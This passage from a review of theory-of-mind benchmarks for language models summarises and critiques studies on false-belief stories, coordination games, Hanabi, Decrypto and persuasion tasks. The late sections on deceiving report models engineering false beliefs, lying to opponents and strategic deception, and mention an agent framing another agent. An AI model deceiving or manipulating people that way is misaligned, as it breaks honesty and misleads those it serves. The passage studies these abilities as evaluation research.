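Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, looked for a similar gap in everyday stories, each only two sentences long. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. There are three questions:

1. Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
2. Will she pay for the chips or report the mould?
3. She paid for them. Was that reasonable?

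If Mary doesn't know there is mould in the Pringles can, she will pay for it, and paying is reasonable. The stories never state what the characters see or think, so the model has to infer that Mary can't see the mould through the can. Language models wrote 3,600 stories on ten themes, such as second-hand goods with hidden faults, and the researchers kept the 1,147 that three human annotators all judged sound.

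They tested 21 models, later including GPT-5. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of them, where guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

The last three are reasoning models and generally did better, though the newest, GPT-5, did worse than o1-preview from the year before. Scores far below 50% on the third question can't come from guessing. The models were judging Mary by the facts in the story, including the one she didn't know.

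In another story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. When asked to think step by step about what the neighbour would do, GPT-4o reasoned about how dangerous the snake was and predicted that the neighbour would call animal control. Its reasoning left out the fact that the neighbour didn't know about the snake. Across all the stories, asking GPT-4o to think step by step raised its score on predicting behaviour only to 62.8%.

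A more specific reminder worked better. When the prompt included Claude 3.5 Sonnet's own answer about awareness, its score rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgement. So Claude could usually infer what Mary will do from what she knows, but often didn't without the reminder. GPT-4o still scored only 42.2% on judgement with the reminder, which suggests that failing to make this inference unprompted wasn't its only problem.

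The wording of the question may explain part of that problem. "Was that reasonable?" could mean reasonable given what Mary knew, or a good idea given the mould. The stories can also be misread because, as Hu and colleagues warn, readers assume that a writer mentions things for a reason. In a two-sentence story, mouldy chips may lead a reader to expect that somebody will find them. But Gu and colleagues report that people who read the same stories answered the three questions more consistently than the models did.

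### From a state of mind to a conversation

SimpleToM's stories are artificial, and the model can see the whole story when it makes its prediction. *DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) uses real conversations from counselling, emotional support and attempts at persuasion, and completely separates inferring mental states from predicting what comes next. In the first task, a model reads part of a conversation and chooses which of four descriptions fits a speaker's belief, desire, intention, emotion, knowledge or trust in the other person. In the second, it sees only a description of all six and chooses which of four continuations came next. The description might be of a client who wants to drink less, fears losing friends over it and has begun to trust the counsellor. *DialToM* withholds the conversation in this task so that models cannot choose a continuation just because it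 is on the same topic.

Most of the 14 models did well on the first task and very badly on the second. GPT-5 scored 93% to 95% on the first, depending on the type of conversation, and 15% to 17% on the second, where guessing would give 25%. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from late 2025, was the exception. It scored 98% to 99% on the first and 80% to 87% on the second, so the gap is not a fixed limit of language models.

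It is less clear what the second task measures. A model with no idea how mental states affect conversation should score about 25% by guessing, but several scored below 10%, so something drew them to the wrong options. GPT-4o wrote both those options and the mental-state descriptions, so the wrong options may have matched its tidy descriptions better than the real continuations did. Yadav and colleagues had human checkers remove unclear items, but they accept that traces of GPT-4o's style may remain. When they replaced the wrong options with excerpts from unrelated conversations, GPT-5's score on the counselling items rose from 15% to 95%.

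The human results don't settle the matter. A professional counsellor got all 20 items in a sample of the second task right, while one of the paper's authors and Gemini 3 Pro each got 16. So an expert can do the task, but the sample is small. Untrained people took only the first task and scored 24% to 32%, about as well as guessing, on questions that were easy for most models. Yadav and colleagues attribute the low scores to demanding texts and wandering attention. There is no useful measure of how ordinary people would do on either task.

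Two further experiments tested whether Gemini 3 Pro was reasoning from the descriptions. In the first, the researchers changed each description to contradict the real continuation and added the option "none of the above". Gemini 3 Pro chose that option 80% to 95% of the time. But Mistral 24B, one of the worst models on the original task, chose it at least 97% of the time, so a high score doesn't require much understanding.

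In the second experiment, they gave Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning traces to Mistral 24B, after masking any mention of the answer's letter. Mistral 24B's score on the counselling items rose from 6% to 60% with these traces, but only to 7% with GPT-5's. However, Gemini 3 Pro's traces still included its arguments for ruling out the other options, so Mistral 24B may have needed only to follow these to the answer.

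Yadav and colleagues describe their second task as a test of functional theory of mind, which usually means choosing one's own actions well given what others think. But in DialToM the model only predicts what other people will say and does not have to act on those predictions.

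## Games that require acting on what a partner knows

In a game, a model's score depends on its own moves, so knowing what another player thinks helps only if the model uses that knowledge. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, therefore distinguish two abilities. Literal theory of mind is the ability to state or predict correctly what another agent believes or will do. Functional theory of mind is the ability to use that knowledge to choose one's own actions well. Psychologists can usually test people on literal theory of mind alone, because people can be expected to act on their own predictions. Riemer and colleagues argue that researchers should not assume the same of language models.

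### An opponent who always plays Rock

In their simplest game, a model plays 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against a program that makes the same move every time. They measure functional theory of mind by regret, which is how many points per round the model falls short of the best possible play. If the program always plays Rock, the sums are easy:

| Model's move | Points | Regret |
|---|---|---|
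| Paper | 1 | 0 |
| Rock | 0 | 1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 2 |

A model that plays all three moves equally often has an average regret of 1. Llama 2 70B, an open model from 2023, had a regret of 0.971, although it predicted the program's next move correctly 96.8% of the time. If it had played the best reply to its own predictions, its regret would have been 0.048. Mixtral had the lowest regret of the language models in this first test, at 0.542, and predicted 96.7% of the moves correctly.

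The standard game-theoretic solution to Rock, Paper, Scissors is to choose among the three moves at random with equal probability, because no opponent can exploit it. This works well against a skilled opponent whose habits are unknown, but it is a poor choice against someone who has just played Rock forty times in a row, because it doesn't take advantage of the pattern.

The contrast between prediction and play is weaker evidence than it looks, because neither requires theory of mind in this game. After a long run of Rock, "Rock" is the most likely next word whether or not the text is about a player. Mixtral's accuracy fell to 59.6% when the researchers asked it a question instead of letting it continue the record of the game. A simple learning program that only keeps a table of how well its moves have scored had a regret of 0.083. Repeating whatever won is enough against an opponent who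 never changes, so the game fails Quesque and Rossetti's mentalizing condition.

In another experiment, the researchers told Llama 3 70B what its opponent was about to play. Its regret was 0.238, no better than the 0.213 it achieved by reasoning step by step without being told. At least part of its trouble was therefore choosing the winning reply to a known move, which doesn't require understanding the opponent.

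DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model from early 2025, showed the opposite pattern. Its regret was only 0.074 against opponents who never changed, but it predicted just 63.7% of their moves. Against an opponent whose moves depended on the model's, its regret rose to 0.906, compared with 0.224 for the table-keeping program. Riemer and colleagues conclude that neither kind of theory of mind implies the other, and their results support this for the models they tested.

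### Four words and no talking

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) introduces EAST, a game that needs only one move and no arithmetic. Two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same four words, in random order. They win if they choose the same word, and they cannot communicate. In one scenario, the players are a tailor and a surgeon, and the words are "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". The game has three conditions, and in each of them both players know exactly who has been told what.

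- **Both know both professions.** "Fabric" suits the tailor and "scalpel" suits the surgeon, but nothing favours one of these over the other. "Stitches" is the only word that suits both, so both should choose it.
- **Only the tailor knows both professions.** The surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring, so the tailor cannot expect "fabric". The surgeon knows that the partner knows about the surgery, and can therefore expect the partner to choose the most surgical word. Both should choose "scalpel".
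- **Neither knows the other's profession.** The tailor's profession is now useless as a guide to what the partner will choose, and so is the surgeon's. They should ignore both and choose "bicycle", the one word that has nothing to do with the others.

Rocca and colleagues expect good reasoning to lead to these choices. The four words stay the same across the three conditions, so no single habit leads to the expected word in all of them. Two copies of a model that always picks the word with the most connections would both choose "stitches" each time. They would always match, but they would match on the expected word only in the first condition. The researchers count matches on other words separately.

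Rocca and colleagues tested 14 models, most of them small, on 10 scenarios in each of three conditions. Each model played 90 games, because every scenario was run with three prompts: one for the answer alone, one for step-by-step reasoning, and one for reasoning about what the other player knew. Gemini 3.1 Pro, by far the strongest model in the study, chose the expected word nearly 100% of the time in the first two conditions, whatever the prompt. It had trouble in the third unless prompted to reason about the other player's knowledge.

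When only one player knew both professions, the other models mostly matched on the expected word in 20% to 30% of games, compared with one game in 16 for two players choosing at random. When they failed, it was usually because the informed player chose "fabric" or "stitches" as if the surgeon knew about the tailoring. When neither player knew the other's profession, most models matched on the expected word in 10% to 30% of games with the most helpful prompt and in almost none with the other prompts. At least one player tended to choose the word for its own profession.

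The right answer is also least certain in the third condition. "Bicycle" stands out because it is unrelated to the other words, but "stitches" stands out too because it links "fabric" and "scalpel". Rocca and colleagues have not yet tested the game on people, so we don't know how often two humans would both choose "bicycle". Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios, which may have given it an advantage, since it matched words to professions using its own associations. The set is also small, with only ten scenarios, two of which are about a tailor and a surgeon and use nearly the same words.

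The researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro read the reasoning traces from lost games. It often found that a player had misstated or ignored what its partner knew, which is a failure of literal theory of mind. But it also found many traces that described both players' knowledge correctly, even though the players ended with different words.

### Secrets in a household

EAST leaves out most of what makes teamwork difficult, but *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes it. The benchmark has 300 tasks in a simulated house, where teams, usually of two or three agents, move objects and open or close furniture. Each agent has private information, is barred from some rooms and can send only a few messages.

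In one task, the team has to put a picture frame on the right cabinet in the kitchen. The first agent knows which cabinet is right but may not enter the kitchen. The second knows where the frame is, and the third knows neither. The first agent spent 15 turns on other jobs before mentioning the cabinet. By then the second had guessed which cabinet to use, and the third had put the frame on the wrong one.

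At the end of each run, the researchers also ask every agent what another agent knows, which lets them compare literal and functional theory of mind on the same task. Each model attempts each task three times, and the results are counted in three ways: the average success rate per run, the share of tasks completed at least once, and the share completed all three times. A model with a 30% chance of success on every run would complete about 66% of tasks at least once, but only 2.7% (0.3³) all three times. Juneja and colleagues emphasise the last measure because a single success may be luck.

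On the hard tasks, the seven models, which included GPT-5.4, o3 and a Gemini Pro model, averaged 45.0% on the questions about knowledge, and none completed any task in all three runs. Comparing these two results overstates the gap, because the first is an average and the second requires success in every run. On single runs the models completed about 5% of the hard tasks on average, and at that rate three successes in a row would be extremely rare. When success in all three runs was required, their average on the knowledge questions also fell, to about 16%. The gap is still large on either measure. Gemini Pro averaged 63.3% on the questions and 6.7% on the tasks, which corresponds to completing eight of the 40 tasks once each and none of them twice.

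The way the researchers chose the tasks also widens the gap between answering questions about what a partner knows and acting on that knowledge. To make the hard set, they showed the task-writing program a selection of earlier tasks, 90% of which leading models had failed. They also describe keeping only tasks that a target model failed under normal conditions. They did not select for wrong answers to the knowledge questions. For the standard set, the share of failed examples was 80%. Five of the seven models did worse on the hard tasks than on the standard ones, but all seven did better on the hard set's questions. Some models did not answer better than they acted on the standard set. Both Gemini models did better at acting (39.2% against 27.5% for Pro, and 42.5% against 27.5% for Flash), and GPT-5.4 scored 17.5% on both.

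Juneja and colleagues tried to rule out failures caused only by clumsy movement. Before accepting a task, they ran it with every agent's secrets revealed to all the others, and rejected it if the agents still failed. Without this check, 51% of the generated tasks could not be completed even with full information. But revealing the secrets also removes the need to send messages. An agent that passes the check and fails the real task may understand what its partner doesn't know, but plan badly when to tell it. Researchers could separate poor understanding from poor planning by giving each agent a correct list of what the others know while keeping messages as limited as before.

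They also read 40 failed runs and attributed 37 to problems with sharing or using knowledge. Some of these attributions are doubtful. In one run, they attributed the failure to an agent not telling the others that it had opened a fridge. But a task counts as complete once the objects are in the right state, regardless of which agents know it, so the agent's silence cannot have caused the failure.

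### Hints for a friend, with an enemy listening

Lupu, Willi and Foerster (2025), in *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*, took the other route and chose a game with few distractions. Decrypto is a board game about word associations, so players need no map of a house and very little record-keeping. Alice and Bob share four secret keywords, for example:

1. star
2. jazz
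3. thunder
4. plane

Each turn, Alice draws a code of three different digits, such as 2-3-4, and gives a public hint for each digit, perhaps "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff". Bob and their opponent Eve both try to guess the code. Eve doesn't know the keywords, but she sees all the earlier hints and codes. If "lightning" stood for 3 last time, "Zeus" probably does too. Alice and Bob lose if Bob guesses wrong twice or Eve guesses right twice, and they win if they survive eight turns. Alice therefore has to find hints that are clear to somebody with the keywords and obscure to somebody without them. (She only has to keep Eve in the dark. In other tests the aim is to change what somebody believes.)

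The researchers recorded ten games in which pairs of people played against Llama 3.1 70B as Eve. They then replayed the games with a model in Bob's place, keeping Alice's hints and Eve's guesses the same, so any difference in results must come from how Bob reads the hints. People won 40% of the games. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, won 16.7%, and no other model won more than 6.7%. With ten games, the difference between people and Claude is only about two wins. Claude misread the code almost as rarely as people did, while most of the other models misread it far more often.

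The researchers learned more from a simpler question, asking Alice to predict Eve's guess once she had given her hints. Most models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, predicted that Eve would get the code right on nearly every turn, but she did so about 52% of the time. They predicted this even on the first turn, when Eve has no earlier hints and there are 24 possible codes. Telling them that Eve did not know the keywords made no difference.

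Planning and communication can't explain this result, because the question is only about what Eve will guess. The models were treating their own knowledge as hers, much as a three-year-old does with Sally. They had also chosen hints that, by their own predictions, would reveal the code to her. Only Llama 3.1 70B avoided the mistake, but it was worse than the others at predicting Eve's actual guesses.

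### Hanabi

In the card game Hanabi, two to five players try to build five coloured stacks, each numbered from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so they can see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends a token to tell a teammate which of their cards have a certain colour or number. Tokens are scarce, so a good player asks why a teammate has given a hint. If a teammate spends a token to tell a player that one of their cards is a 2, the player can probably play that card now.

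Researchers in multi-agent learning adopted Hanabi as a test of cooperation well before language models could play it. Programs trained by reinforcement learning scored about 24 out of 25 when paired with copies of themselves, but much lower with unfamiliar partners.

*LLM-HANABI* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) had 14 models play Hanabi in teams of five, with 30 to 50 games per model. Whenever a player gave a hint, it wrote down its reason and how it expected the teammate to interpret the hint, and the teammate wrote down its actual interpretation. Another language model then compared the notes and scored them. The first-order score measures how well the teammate understood the reason for the hint, and the second-order score measures how well the hinter predicted the teammate's interpretation.

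DeepSeek R1 played best, with 30.0 points out of 100 (7.5 on the usual scale), followed by GPT-4.1 with 28.6. Points correlated more strongly with first-order scores (0.76) than with second-order scores (0.58), and Liang and colleagues conclude that understanding a partner's hint matters more than predicting how one's own will be taken. With 14 models, the difference could easily be chance. The correlations also cannot show that theory of mind improved play, since a more capable model is likely to do better at both. Llama 3.3 70B had the second-best second-order score but only 7.2 points, so explaining hints well was not enough to play well.

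*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026), a later and larger study, shows how much the set-up matters. It tested 17 models in teams of two to five. DeepSeek R1 and the other reasoning models generally scored above 13 out of 25 even with a minimal prompt, and the best reached 15 to 18, compared with roughly 18 to 23 for experienced people. R1 did much better here than in LLM-Hanabi. Team size does not explain the difference, because R1's scores in this study did not clearly fall as teams grew.

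Ramesh and colleagues also tested how much record-keeping affects scores. In one version, the game software listed what each card could still be, given all the hints so far. In another, the models had to work this out and keep their own notes from turn to turn. Without the list, o3 scored about 1.2 points lower, Grok 3 Mini 2.1, and o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro 3.7 each. State tracking therefore accounts for a good part of some models' difficulties, but even with the list the models scored below good human players. Some of the remaining gap comes from poor judgement about risk. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to play aggressively until it had lost two of its three lives, and sometimes lost the third before the deck ran out.

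### Why a team loses

*ToMAS* (2026), a small benchmark built from real failures of teams of agents, warns that not every coordination failure is a failure of theory of mind, since some come from badly designed procedures or misuse of tools. It also cites work in which capable models cooperated poorly even though helping had no downside for them, which is a different fault from misjudging what a partner knows.

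The cleanest way to test whether a model uses its beliefs is to hold their accuracy constant. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) compares two agents that were about equally good at predicting what their teammate was doing. The one that could drop its current plan when its belief about the teammate changed coordinated better. In one layout, its measured gap between belief and action fell from 0.41 to 0.20. The problem was an outdated plan, rather than ignorance of the partner or an inability to act. Dropping the plan helped less in a layout where the agent's planning was the weak point.

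### When a team wins by habit

A win can also give a false impression that the players reasoned about each other. For example, two strangers might each have to name a number from 1 to 100 and get a prize if they match. Many people say 1, 50 or 100, so a pair who both like round numbers may win without thinking about each other.

In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave models questions of this kind that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The three instructions were to just pick an answer, to guess what somebody else would pick, or to try to match a partner. When told just to pick, the main group of seven open models agreed with each other more often than people did. Since that instruction mentions no partner, their agreement must come from shared habits. The models' advantage shrank with the other two instructions,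 and people in Nottingham did clearly better than the models. More reasoning did not help. One model wrote long justifications and then took the first option on its list, although the order was random. Teams from the same model family matched more often, as expected if they share habits.

The simplest Decrypto players built by Lupu and colleagues choose and decode hints using a fixed table of how similar words are. When partners Alice and Bob use the same table, they can use obscure hints and still beat every language model tested, without representing what anybody believes. When their tables differ, most games with such hints end in misunderstanding. For example, "oil" is among the 50 words closest to "fire" in one table but not among the closest thousand in the other.

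Changing partners is therefore the best way to check whether a team's success depends on shared conventions. EAST lacks this control because every model played with a copy of itself, although a single shared habit cannot produce the expected word in all three conditions. Ramesh and colleagues mixed partners in Hanabi, using one pair of models. Teams of Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points and teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3. Replacing one o4-mini with Grok 3 Mini raised the score by up to about 1.7 points. It is encouraging that the mixed teams' scores did not collapse, as those of earlier reinforcement-learning programs did with unfamiliar partners, but both models learned from much the same human writing and may have picked up the same conventions from it.

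*Agentic Large Language Models* suggests two possible reasons why a model might describe its partner's knowledge correctly and still lose. The model may be able to work out what its partner knows but not do so unless asked, or its internal representation of the partner's beliefs may not affect its choice of move. Better results from improved prompts can support the first explanation, but they don't rule out the second. The overview proposes altering the represented belief directly during a game of Hanabi, without asking the model about beliefs, and checking whether its next move changes.

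## Tests of influencing others' beliefs and knowing one's own ignorance

A Hanabi player gives hints to change what a teammate believes, but only as a means of winning the game. In some newer tests, the belief itself is the goal, and the model has to get someone to believe a particular thing or make a particular choice. It can do this by arranging what they see or choosing what to tell them, and either may require it to notice first what it does not know.

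### Arranging what people see

In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) test whether a model can cause a false belief, rather than watch a character acquire one as in the Sally-Anne task. Their benchmark, NCP-ExploreToM, places the model in the scene and uses the formal language of the ExploreToM generator to record what each character has seen. The model can send characters in and out of rooms, go to other rooms itself, move objects, and change an object's properties, such as a laptop's charge. It cannot persuade characters by talking to them. They always go where it sends them and believe only what they have seen.

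One goal has three parts: Olivia believes that the laptop is in the break room, Olivia is in the cafeteria, and the laptop is in reception. This plan achieves it:

1. Go to the break room with Olivia and the laptop.
2. Send Olivia to the cafeteria.
3. Take the laptop to reception.

If the model swapped the last two steps, Olivia would see the laptop being moved. Second-order goals need more planning. If, for example, Olivia must also be wrong about what Liam thinks, the model could bring Liam to the break room too and let him watch the last step. Olivia would then wrongly believe that he still thinks the laptop is there.

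The researchers wrote 120 goals and set each in five places, including a hospital and a wedding reception, which makes 600 tasks. In 440 of them, somebody has to end up with a false belief. Six models attempted every task, and 40 people did 15 tasks each by dragging figures around a screen. (In a pilot, people had done unexpectedly badly with a text version like the one the models used.)

Each task also has a question-and-answer version. The researchers generated a story in which the goal comes true, then asked about each part of the goal: where Olivia thinks the laptop is, where she is, and where the laptop is. A model passed only if it got every answer right. The table gives the percentage of tasks passed. The figures for true beliefs are calculated from variances that Slater and colleagues published.

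| | Producing true beliefs | Producing false beliefs | Answering questions about false beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89 | 55 | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 88 | 80 | 77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64 | 48 | 81 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 77 | 36 | 81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69 | 34 | 84 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 88 | 0.2 | 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 86 | 0 | 7 |

GPT-5, which dates from August 2025, passed about 80% of all the tasks and was the only model to do better than people.

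Slater and colleagues argue that producing even a true belief requires theory of mind here, because the model has to make sure that the character sees the relevant event. Results from the two Haiku models, the oldest and weakest of the six, cast doubt on this. They almost never produced a false belief, yet they produced true ones about as often as people did. Because all the characters start in the same room, a model can probably often produce a true belief just by moving objects to where the goal requires them while everyone watches.

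The researchers also call the better results on true beliefs a good sign for safety, since models may be better at honest tasks than at deceptive ones. But the gap is only eight points for GPT-5, much smaller than the gap for people. It also reflects the extra planning needed to hide an event rather than show it, so a more capable planner can be expected to close the gap.

For three of the models, acting was much harder than answering questions. Sonnet 4.5 passed 172 false-belief tasks only when they were posed as questions and 26 only when they required action. GPT-5 did about equally well on both, whereas other researchers found a gap between knowing and acting in games. GPT-5 did not always pass the same tasks in both forms, as it passed 62 only as questions and 74 only as actions. Slater and colleagues suggest that models trained as agents may cope better with tasks that look like an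 agent's work. Another possible reason is that a model that acts can choose a plan it finds easy to follow, whereas the questions are about somebody else's story.

GPT-5's pass rate also varied more from place to place than people's did, with a standard deviation of about five percentage points, compared with one for people. Slater and colleagues think models may rely more on associations with particular words and less on one general ability. The evidence for this is modest, because with 120 tasks in each place, chance alone could produce a spread of up to about 3.5 points for GPT-5.

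### Choosing what to reveal

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduced MindGames, a test in which a persuader has to talk a listener into choosing one of three proposals. The persuader knows all the facts and may leave some out, but cannot lie. The listener is a program that picks whichever proposal looks best by its own values. It answers questions truthfully but never volunteers information.

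Suppose the proposals are about AI policy, and the listener likes public trust and dislikes fast development. The listener scores each proposal by adding a point for each effect it likes and subtracting one for each it dislikes. The persuader wants the listener to choose proposal A.

| What the listener knows | A | B | C | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C raises trust | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| Also that A slows development and C speeds it up | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
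| Also that B slows development and raises trust | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

The persuader has to reveal the two facts in the second row and keep quiet about B. Every game has this structure. Of the nine facts, two are necessary, two spoil the result and five make no difference. A persuader who reveals facts at random, *n* times and possibly with repeats, therefore wins with this probability:

P(win) = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

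The first factor is the chance of avoiding both spoiling facts, and the second is the chance that both necessary facts then come up. Their product is highest at six facts, where it is 7.5%.

In one condition the persuader can see what the listener knows and values, while in the other this information is hidden and the persuader has to ask for it. The researchers compared 124 people with several models, chiefly OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model from September 2024. When the information was hidden, people won 29% of games, 11 points more than o1-preview, which did not reliably beat a 10% baseline. When it was visible, o1-preview won 78% and people won 22%. A follow-up by much the same team, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, found the same pattern in o3, a model from April 2025, which won 6% of games with the information hidden and 65% with it visible.

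The models could work out what to reveal, but they rarely began by finding out what they needed to know. In its first message, o1-preview revealed 2.3 facts on average, while people revealed 0.5 and asked more questions. Moore and colleagues conclude that people ask because they have a causal model of the listener, and that language models lack one.

Their own variations on the game suggest a narrower problem. When o1-preview had to choose on each turn between asking and revealing, it won 80% of games with the information still hidden. In another variation, an example of a well-played game raised its score to 60%. Each variation had only 20 games, but a model that didn't understand how knowledge and preferences lead to choices would be very unlikely to have used the answers so well. The follow-up acknowledges that poor planning over several turns, or the listener's unnatural silence, might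 also explain the failures.

In the follow-up's second experiment, people played the listener, using values that the researchers assigned to them. With the information hidden, o3 won 51% of games and human persuaders won 34%, a difference that could be due to chance. o3 did this while asking about the listener's knowledge or values less than once every two games, and its messages would have persuaded the program in only 2% of those games. Human listeners often say what they want without being asked, and may do the persuader a favour when two options look equally good to them. They never chose worse than the program would have on the same information, and chose better in 19% of games, so they had not been fooled into bad choices. Success at persuasion is therefore poor evidence that the persuader has understood the listener.

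### Tell, ask or pass

A persuader who never asks questions may not realize that it lacks information. Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, tested whether models notice their own ignorance and keep track of what others know. The model is player A in a text game, with B as its teammate and C and D as opponents. It reads a story in which people come and go and put things in containers, and is then told which player will have to say what is in one of the containers. A correct answer earns that player's team a point. Before the answer, the model can tell another player what is in a container, ask another player, or pass. Telling or asking deducts half a point, and passing deducts nothing.

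There are four conditions, and the stories address the model as "you":

- **Own knowledge.** C puts an apple in the box, and you leave while the others stay. You will have to say what is in the box. Somebody may have moved the apple, so you should ask B. If you had stayed in the room, you should pass.
- **Teammate's knowledge.** B sees a ball go into the bag and leaves, and C then replaces it with a banana. B will have to answer, so you should tell B about the banana. If B had stayed, you should pass.
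- **True or false belief.** B sees a brick go into the box and leaves. If nobody touches it afterwards, B is right despite having left, and you should pass. If somebody swaps it for a stapler, you should tell B.
- **Teammate or opponent.** C leaves before an orange replaces the ball in the bag, and C will have to answer. You would tell a teammate, but C is an opponent, so you should pass. A lie also counts as correct.

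A player who always made the same one of the two plausible moves would score 50% in each condition. Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024 and ten people. The people did well in every condition. Without a reasoning trace, the most recent models matched people at judging what others knew, but every model stayed near chance at judging its own knowledge. With a reasoning trace, the best models were close to perfect in all four conditions.

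Ackerman's claim that models older than GPT-5 failed every test without a reasoning trace is too sweeping, since GPT-4o scored 90% on the teammate's knowledge. Not all the newer models had mastered other people's beliefs. GPT-5.2 scored 98% on true and false beliefs, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60%. The most common mistake was telling B something B already knew, and models made it far less often when they could reason first.

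To find out what made the task difficult, Ackerman gave some of the more successful models two easier versions to answer without a reasoning trace. One replaced the story with a list of what each player knew. The other kept the story but asked a direct question, such as "Does B know for certain what the box currently contains?" The table gives average percentages for seven models, or six for the direct questions.

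| Condition | Move, from the story | Move, from the list | Direct question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own knowledge | 53 | 92 | 62 |
| Teammate's knowledge | 89 | 98 | 95 |
| True or false belief | 64 | 97 | 99.7 (what B wrongly believes) |
| Teammate or opponent | 61 | 77 | not tested |

The models nearly always knew what B wrongly believed but often did not use this knowledge to choose a move. When given the list, they mostly chose well, so they had understood the rules. A reasoning trace may help because the model writes such a list for itself.

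Ackerman also made the stories more complex. Adding events that changed nobody's knowledge had little consistent effect on models without a trace. Adding changes in what somebody knew, such as swaps that made B's belief false and then true again, lowered their scores. This suggests that the successful models were tracking the players' knowledge and had trouble with many changes at once, although it does not show how they tracked it.

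### Its own ignorance or that of a character called "you"

Ackerman interprets the low scores on own knowledge as a failure of self-modelling, in which the models do not treat themselves as players subject to the same rules. Part of the failure may come from the scoring. A player who asks B and then answers correctly gains the team half a point overall, while one who passes gains it a whole point if the apple is still in the box. Passing is therefore the better choice whenever the apple is more likely than not to be there, even for a player who knows that it may be gone. But the direct question carries no penalty, and the models still got only 62% of those right. Six of the seven models also chose perfectly from the list, where the scoring was the same.

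A bigger problem is that the conditions differ in more than whose knowledge is tested. When B is ignorant, the model has read about the swap that B missed. When "you" are ignorant, the story stops after you leave, and the model has to realise that something unmentioned may have happened. The rules warn of this, but readers usually assume that a story includes whatever matters. In one failed attempt, DeepSeek-R1 reasoned that "we must assume that nothing else happened". The list included the idea missing from that reasoning, that things can happen while models are out of the room.

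A further test could separate the two explanations by telling the same story about a character called Alice, leaving out everything she could not see, and asking whether she knows for certain what is in the box. A model that also failed this version would have trouble reasoning about unreported events, whoever missed them. If it passed with Alice but failed with "you", the case for a problem with self-modelling would be much stronger.

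Ackerman's one piece of evidence for that reading is that reasoning traces using "I" led to the right move more often than traces using "you". However, very heavy use of "I" was associated with repeated claims to know the answer, and the choice of pronoun may be a by-product of whatever made the reasoning succeed.

The "you" in these tests is a character in a room that the model has never been in. A model could answer every question about this character correctly and still be a poor judge of which facts it knows or how it reached an answer. Evidence on this kind of introspection is mixed. According to the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), models can sometimes detect a concept that researchers have inserted into their internal activity, but the ability is fragile, and DeepSeek-R1 could not tell how long its own reasoning traces were.

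### Teaching and deceiving

Teachers and con artists both choose a belief for someone else and work out what that person must see or hear to form it. Slater and colleagues give the example of an assistant that points out current flight data so that its user realises a friend's plane will be late. An agent that had done something wrong could use the same skill to leave evidence implicating another agent. The researchers chose the beliefs in their tests, so GPT-5's score measures how well it can carry out such a plan, not when it would choose to deceive.

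The weaknesses these studies found would mostly make a model less helpful. A tutor who explains fractions without asking how the pupil got the wrong answer makes the same mistake as o1-preview. An assistant that read a shared document in the morning should check it again before quoting it in the afternoon, because a colleague may have edited it since. The models in Ackerman's game rarely took such precautions without a reasoning trace.

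Researchers have long treated deception as evidence of theory of mind. Keller and Eisenmann trace the argument to Wimmer and Perner, who pointed out that a deceiver has to plan for someone else to hold a false belief. Keller and Eisenmann also describe a test by Hagendorff (2024) in which a burglar asks where an expensive item is, and GPT-4 consistently suggested pointing to the wrong room. A model could have learned that answer from crime stories, but moving Olivia and the laptop in the right order is harder to explain this way.

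Experience with an opponent seems to help too. In *Readable Minds* (2026), language models that played long sessions of poker built up detailed models of their opponents only if their memory lasted through the session. Players without expert knowledge of poker modelled their opponents equally well but deceived them less precisely.

In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) tested two families of open models in guessing games and simulated stock trading, and found that output could look deceptive without coming from a deceptive mechanism. But in other experiments, changing what the recipient knew changed the model's preference for deceiving them. This is better evidence that the model took the recipient's knowledge into account, though Shkolnikov adds that even a deceptive mechanism would not show that the model was acting as an agent in its own right.

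*From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) lists theory of mind as one of three abilities that strategic deception requires, along with situational awareness and the pursuit of goals. It takes documented cases as proof that models can deceive, and examines the conditions under which they will.

Ackerman's game gives a small part of the answer. Its rules permit lying, as poker permits bluffing. Models with a reasoning trace lied to opponents more than models without one, and were better at limiting their lies to opponents who would otherwise have answered correctly. But the latest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lied less than their predecessors, even though newer models were generally better at working out what other players knew. Ackerman suggests that the companies' character training may be the reason.

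## What happens inside a model that passes

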